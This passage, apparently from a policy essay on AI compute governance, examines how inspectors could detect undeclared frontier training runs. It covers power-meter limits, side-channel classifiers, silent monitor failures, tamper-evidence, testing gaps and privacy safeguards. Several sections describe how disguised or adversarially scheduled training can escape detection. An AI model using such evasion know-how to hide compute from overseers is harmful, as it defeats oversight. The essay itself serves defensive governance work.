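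An AI inspectorate could set similar goals. As an illustration, it might aim to detect any undeclared run of 10²⁶ FLOP within 30 days, with 90% probability and no more than one false alarm per site per year. Without such goals, nobody can say whether catching 87% of disguised runs in a day is good enough.

*Coverage* is the share of relevant activity that the system can observe. According to *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities* (Arno, 2022), the IAEA's inspections are meant to cover every plausible way of acquiring material for a bomb, including secret facilities. Scher and Thiergart treat finding AI chips and checking what known chips are doing as separate goals, so a monitoring system needs a coverage figure for each. By early December 2026, Epoch AI had located 46% of the world's AI compute. Even a perfect classifier at every one of those sites would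 leave more than half of the world's AI compute unwatched, and a violator who knew which sites were monitored would avoid them.

Coverage can also be incomplete within a single building. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, used measurements on Nvidia A100 chips to calculate how much hidden computing a power meter could fail to rule out, assuming the declared work really took place. In the worst case, it was 116% of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because they express capacity in the number format of the declared work, and hidden work might use a faster one. An adversarial schedule hid at least 41%. If the inspector could also re-run the declared work and impose other restrictions, the worst case fell to 5.9%.

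This difference can determine whether a hidden run could exceed a reporting threshold. In the accounting example, 100,000 H100s running for 90 days had a theoretical capacity of about 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the A100 percentages applied to them, a hidden run using 41% of that capacity would total 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, well above the 10²⁶ threshold, while one using 5.9% would total 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than half the threshold. Total energy use is therefore weak evidence unless somebody also checks the declared work.

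A detector also has to handle *unfamiliar cases*, meaning programs, chips and disguises that its designers did not use to build it. Kimpson tested this with two published versions of the classifier from *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. The version that Gargiulo and Kulp had fitted only to ordinary work missed one of his three runs of one kind of disguised training. The version they had also fitted to disguised training caught all three but wrongly flagged every window in which his model was processing prompts.

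Kimpson used the same type of chip as Gargiulo and Kulp, but his model was far smaller (168 million parameters against at least 4 billion), and his set-up differed in other ways. His results show that nobody can assume their method will be 97% accurate in another set-up without fresh tests, though they don't show that the method is bad.

Kimpson's own approach requires less knowledge of disguises but more knowledge of legitimate work. When he left prompt-reading out of the reference recordings, his monitor flagged all prompt-reading as undeclared. With a reference recorded in about four minutes on one day, the monitor flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days. A cloud company with thousands of customers would have to record a lot of legitimate work.

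### Tampering, delay and independence

*Resistance to tampering* depends on who is tampering. Ansari distinguishes commercial firms, well-funded groups and states, and argues that monitoring hardware should be tamper-evident, so that inspectors would know somebody had interfered with it even if they couldn't prevent it. This is more realistic than making hardware that nobody can break, but it helps only if the rules treat interference as a violation or at least as grounds for an inspection.

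A monitor can fail without any visible sign. Kimpson calls a failure loud if the monitor raises alarms on permitted work, and silent if it misses hidden training without raising such alarms. A badly calibrated version of his monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no alarms on declared work, so its records looked cleaner than those of the working version. Corrupt reference recordings can also cause silent failures, so he recommends that inspectors be present during the recording to confirm that no training is taking place.

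Inspectors can check for silent failures by running a known training job and seeing whether the monitor flags it. In Kimpson's experiment, the working monitor flagged all the known training and the badly calibrated one flagged 0.17%. But a monitor that only partly works can pass an easy test, so the known job has to resemble the hidden training inspectors are worried about.

*Delay* should be measured from the start of the violation until somebody can act on it. An alarm that sounds within three seconds is of little use if deciding how to respond takes six weeks. In that time, a developer with 10,000 H100s would complete less than a sixth of a 10²⁶ FLOP run, but one with 100,000 would finish the run in about four weeks. Developers took months to notice some of the 2026 break-ins, which would be too long in either case.

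*Independence* means that the evidence should not depend on the word of the party under investigation. According to Ansari, the US, the EU and the UK have all relied on developers' own compute figures, without any technical means of checking them. The Federation of American Scientists recommends satellite images as an additional source because companies' announcements and permits are not reliable enough alone. Different pieces of evidence should also be independent of each other, since a permit, a press release and a journalist's article may all repeat one number from the same company.

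The *burden on lawful users* includes equipment, slower computing, staff time and the consequences of false alarms. Equipment may be the smallest part. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that taps on a data centre's external connections would cost less than 0.01% of the site's upfront cost, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. Tapping the much heavier traffic inside the building would be harder, but external taps would reveal less about an ordinary training run, because most of its communication stays inside.

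### Tests that researchers have done, and tests that are missing

Researchers have mostly tested detectors on *held-out workloads*, programs they didn't use to fit the classifier. Rahman and Tajdari, Gargiulo and Kulp, and Kimpson all did some version of this. This test is necessary, but the same people usually choose the programs for both fitting and testing, so they can leave something important out of both without realising it.

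These experiments are also too small to confirm very low error rates. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of innocent jobs cause a false alarm, a tester needs about 3,000 independent innocent jobs with no false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari's collection has 537 non-training runs, many of them repeats of the same program. So nobody has good evidence that a detector's false-positive rate on real jobs is as low as the cloud company would need.

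*Independent adversarial testing* means that outsiders with a reason to succeed try to defeat the detector. Rahman and Tajdari invited outsiders to try this on their classifier, but no outside team appears to have published an attempt. The closest thing so far is Kimpson's trial of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers, which revealed problems that their own tests had not. Kimpson is a fellow researcher, though, and he did not tailor his disguises to the detector.

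A *public test bed* would give many teams the same known workloads to measure. Amodo Design, an engineering firm, already hosts a small one, an H200 chip fitted with measuring equipment for security research. Kimpson used it, as did Gargiulo and Kulp. They have published their recordings, so others can try new methods without buying a chip. But these recordings come from one chip at a time, and detectors for frontier training have to work on thousands.

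Public computing centres could supply the large-scale data that is missing. Leading AI companies have large clusters but are unlikely to publish what each chip was doing. A public centre that trains an open model has less reason to keep this secret. Researchers used the Swiss supercomputer Alps, which has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips, to develop Apertus, a language model with published parameters and training data. Labelled readings from a project like this would include the failures, restarts and mixed workloads that short laboratory runs lack. Because the participants would have agreed to be monitored, the readings would help measure how often honest work causes false alarms, but would provide very little evidence about how well a system detects disguised work.

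*Pilots* would test whether a system functions in a working data centre. The UK AI Security Institute's pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined is relevant, but it concerned confidential safety tests on a model, not detecting training. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a full design that could be piloted. Network taps would record evidence of the work on each chip, and inspectors would re-run random samples of that work on several different trusted machines to check it.

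The most useful test for governance would be an exercise that runs from alarm to decision, and nobody appears to have held one for hidden training. A regulator could have a small team start an undeclared but harmless training run at a cloud company, on a date the company's monitoring staff don't know. Observers would record whether the monitor flagged the run, when somebody read the alarm, whether the company identified the customer, when the report reached the regulator and what it decided. Some exercises should use an innocent job that resembles training, because otherwise an authority that reacts strongly to everything would get a perfect score.

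Exercises like this would slowly replace the invented numbers in the table with measured ones. If 10 out of 20 exercises ended in a suitable decision, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. But even one exercise could reveal that nobody reads the reporting inbox at night.

### Surveillance and trade secrets

Companies and their users have good reasons to object to this measurement. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a legal summary of draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, points out that AI workloads often use large amounts of sensitive data, some of it covered by health and privacy laws. Developers also have valuable secrets of their own, since a rival who learned how a leading company trains its models could save years of research.

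*Content-blind* readings, the usual answer to concerns about confidentiality, contain none of the customer's data, code or model parameters. Rahman and Tajdari's nine readings are of this kind. Such readings protect confidentiality only in part, because a competitor who saw several months of power and memory use could still learn when a company began a big training run and how many chips it used.

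More detailed physical measurements, such as those from a probe that records millions of times a second, may reveal secrets that the inspector doesn't need. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which researchers recovered the structure and parameters of models from physical signals, or reconstructed users' text from the internal routing of certain models.

Inspectors can reduce this risk by using the coarsest measurement that answers their question. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, reading a building's power meter twice a second was enough to detect undisguised training. Because such a meter measures the combined power use of many chips, it would reveal far less about any one model. Baker and colleagues make a similar argument for AI compute accounting, which they expect to be less intrusive than accounting for other resources such as electricity or algorithms.

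Stronger checks need access to the work itself, so confidentiality has to be protected by restricting what leaves the building. *A system overview* acknowledges that its network taps would capture business secrets and customers' data, so its design limits what the inspector receives. Another option is attestation, in which a chip proves to an outsider that it is genuine and has current security updates. Confidential computing can extend the proof to the code that the chip runs, as a speaker explains in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. An operator could then prove a specific claim without handing over the model. These technologies still have security flaws, so it is doubtful that they would withstand a hostile state.

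Another reply is to set high thresholds, so that monitoring applies only to customers with thousands of chips. University laboratories and small start-ups would never use enough compute to trigger closer scrutiny. The chip-hour warnings that Ansari describes would also need no access to data or code. But governments can lower thresholds, and will have a reason to as developers need less compute for the same capability. The US limit on remote access for Chinese companies already applies at about 750 H100s.

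That leaves *limits on data use*, which specify who may see the readings, for what purpose and for how long. Reuel and colleagues warn that technical solutions to social problems can lack democratic oversight, and this seems the most serious objection to compute monitoring. Better engineering can protect most trade secrets, but it can't stop a government from using lawfully collected readings for a new purpose. That requires a law, and courts or an independent body that can enforce it against the government.

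Requiring providers to delete all readings after 30 days would protect their customers against later misuse, but it would also destroy evidence of violations that nobody had noticed yet. Anthropic found its earliest break-in by searching old records 12 to 16 weeks after it happened. A reasonable compromise would be to delete detailed readings early, keep daily totals of chip-hours for several years, and release the totals only under a warrant. Investigators could not identify a training run from the totals, but they would see which customers could have completed one.
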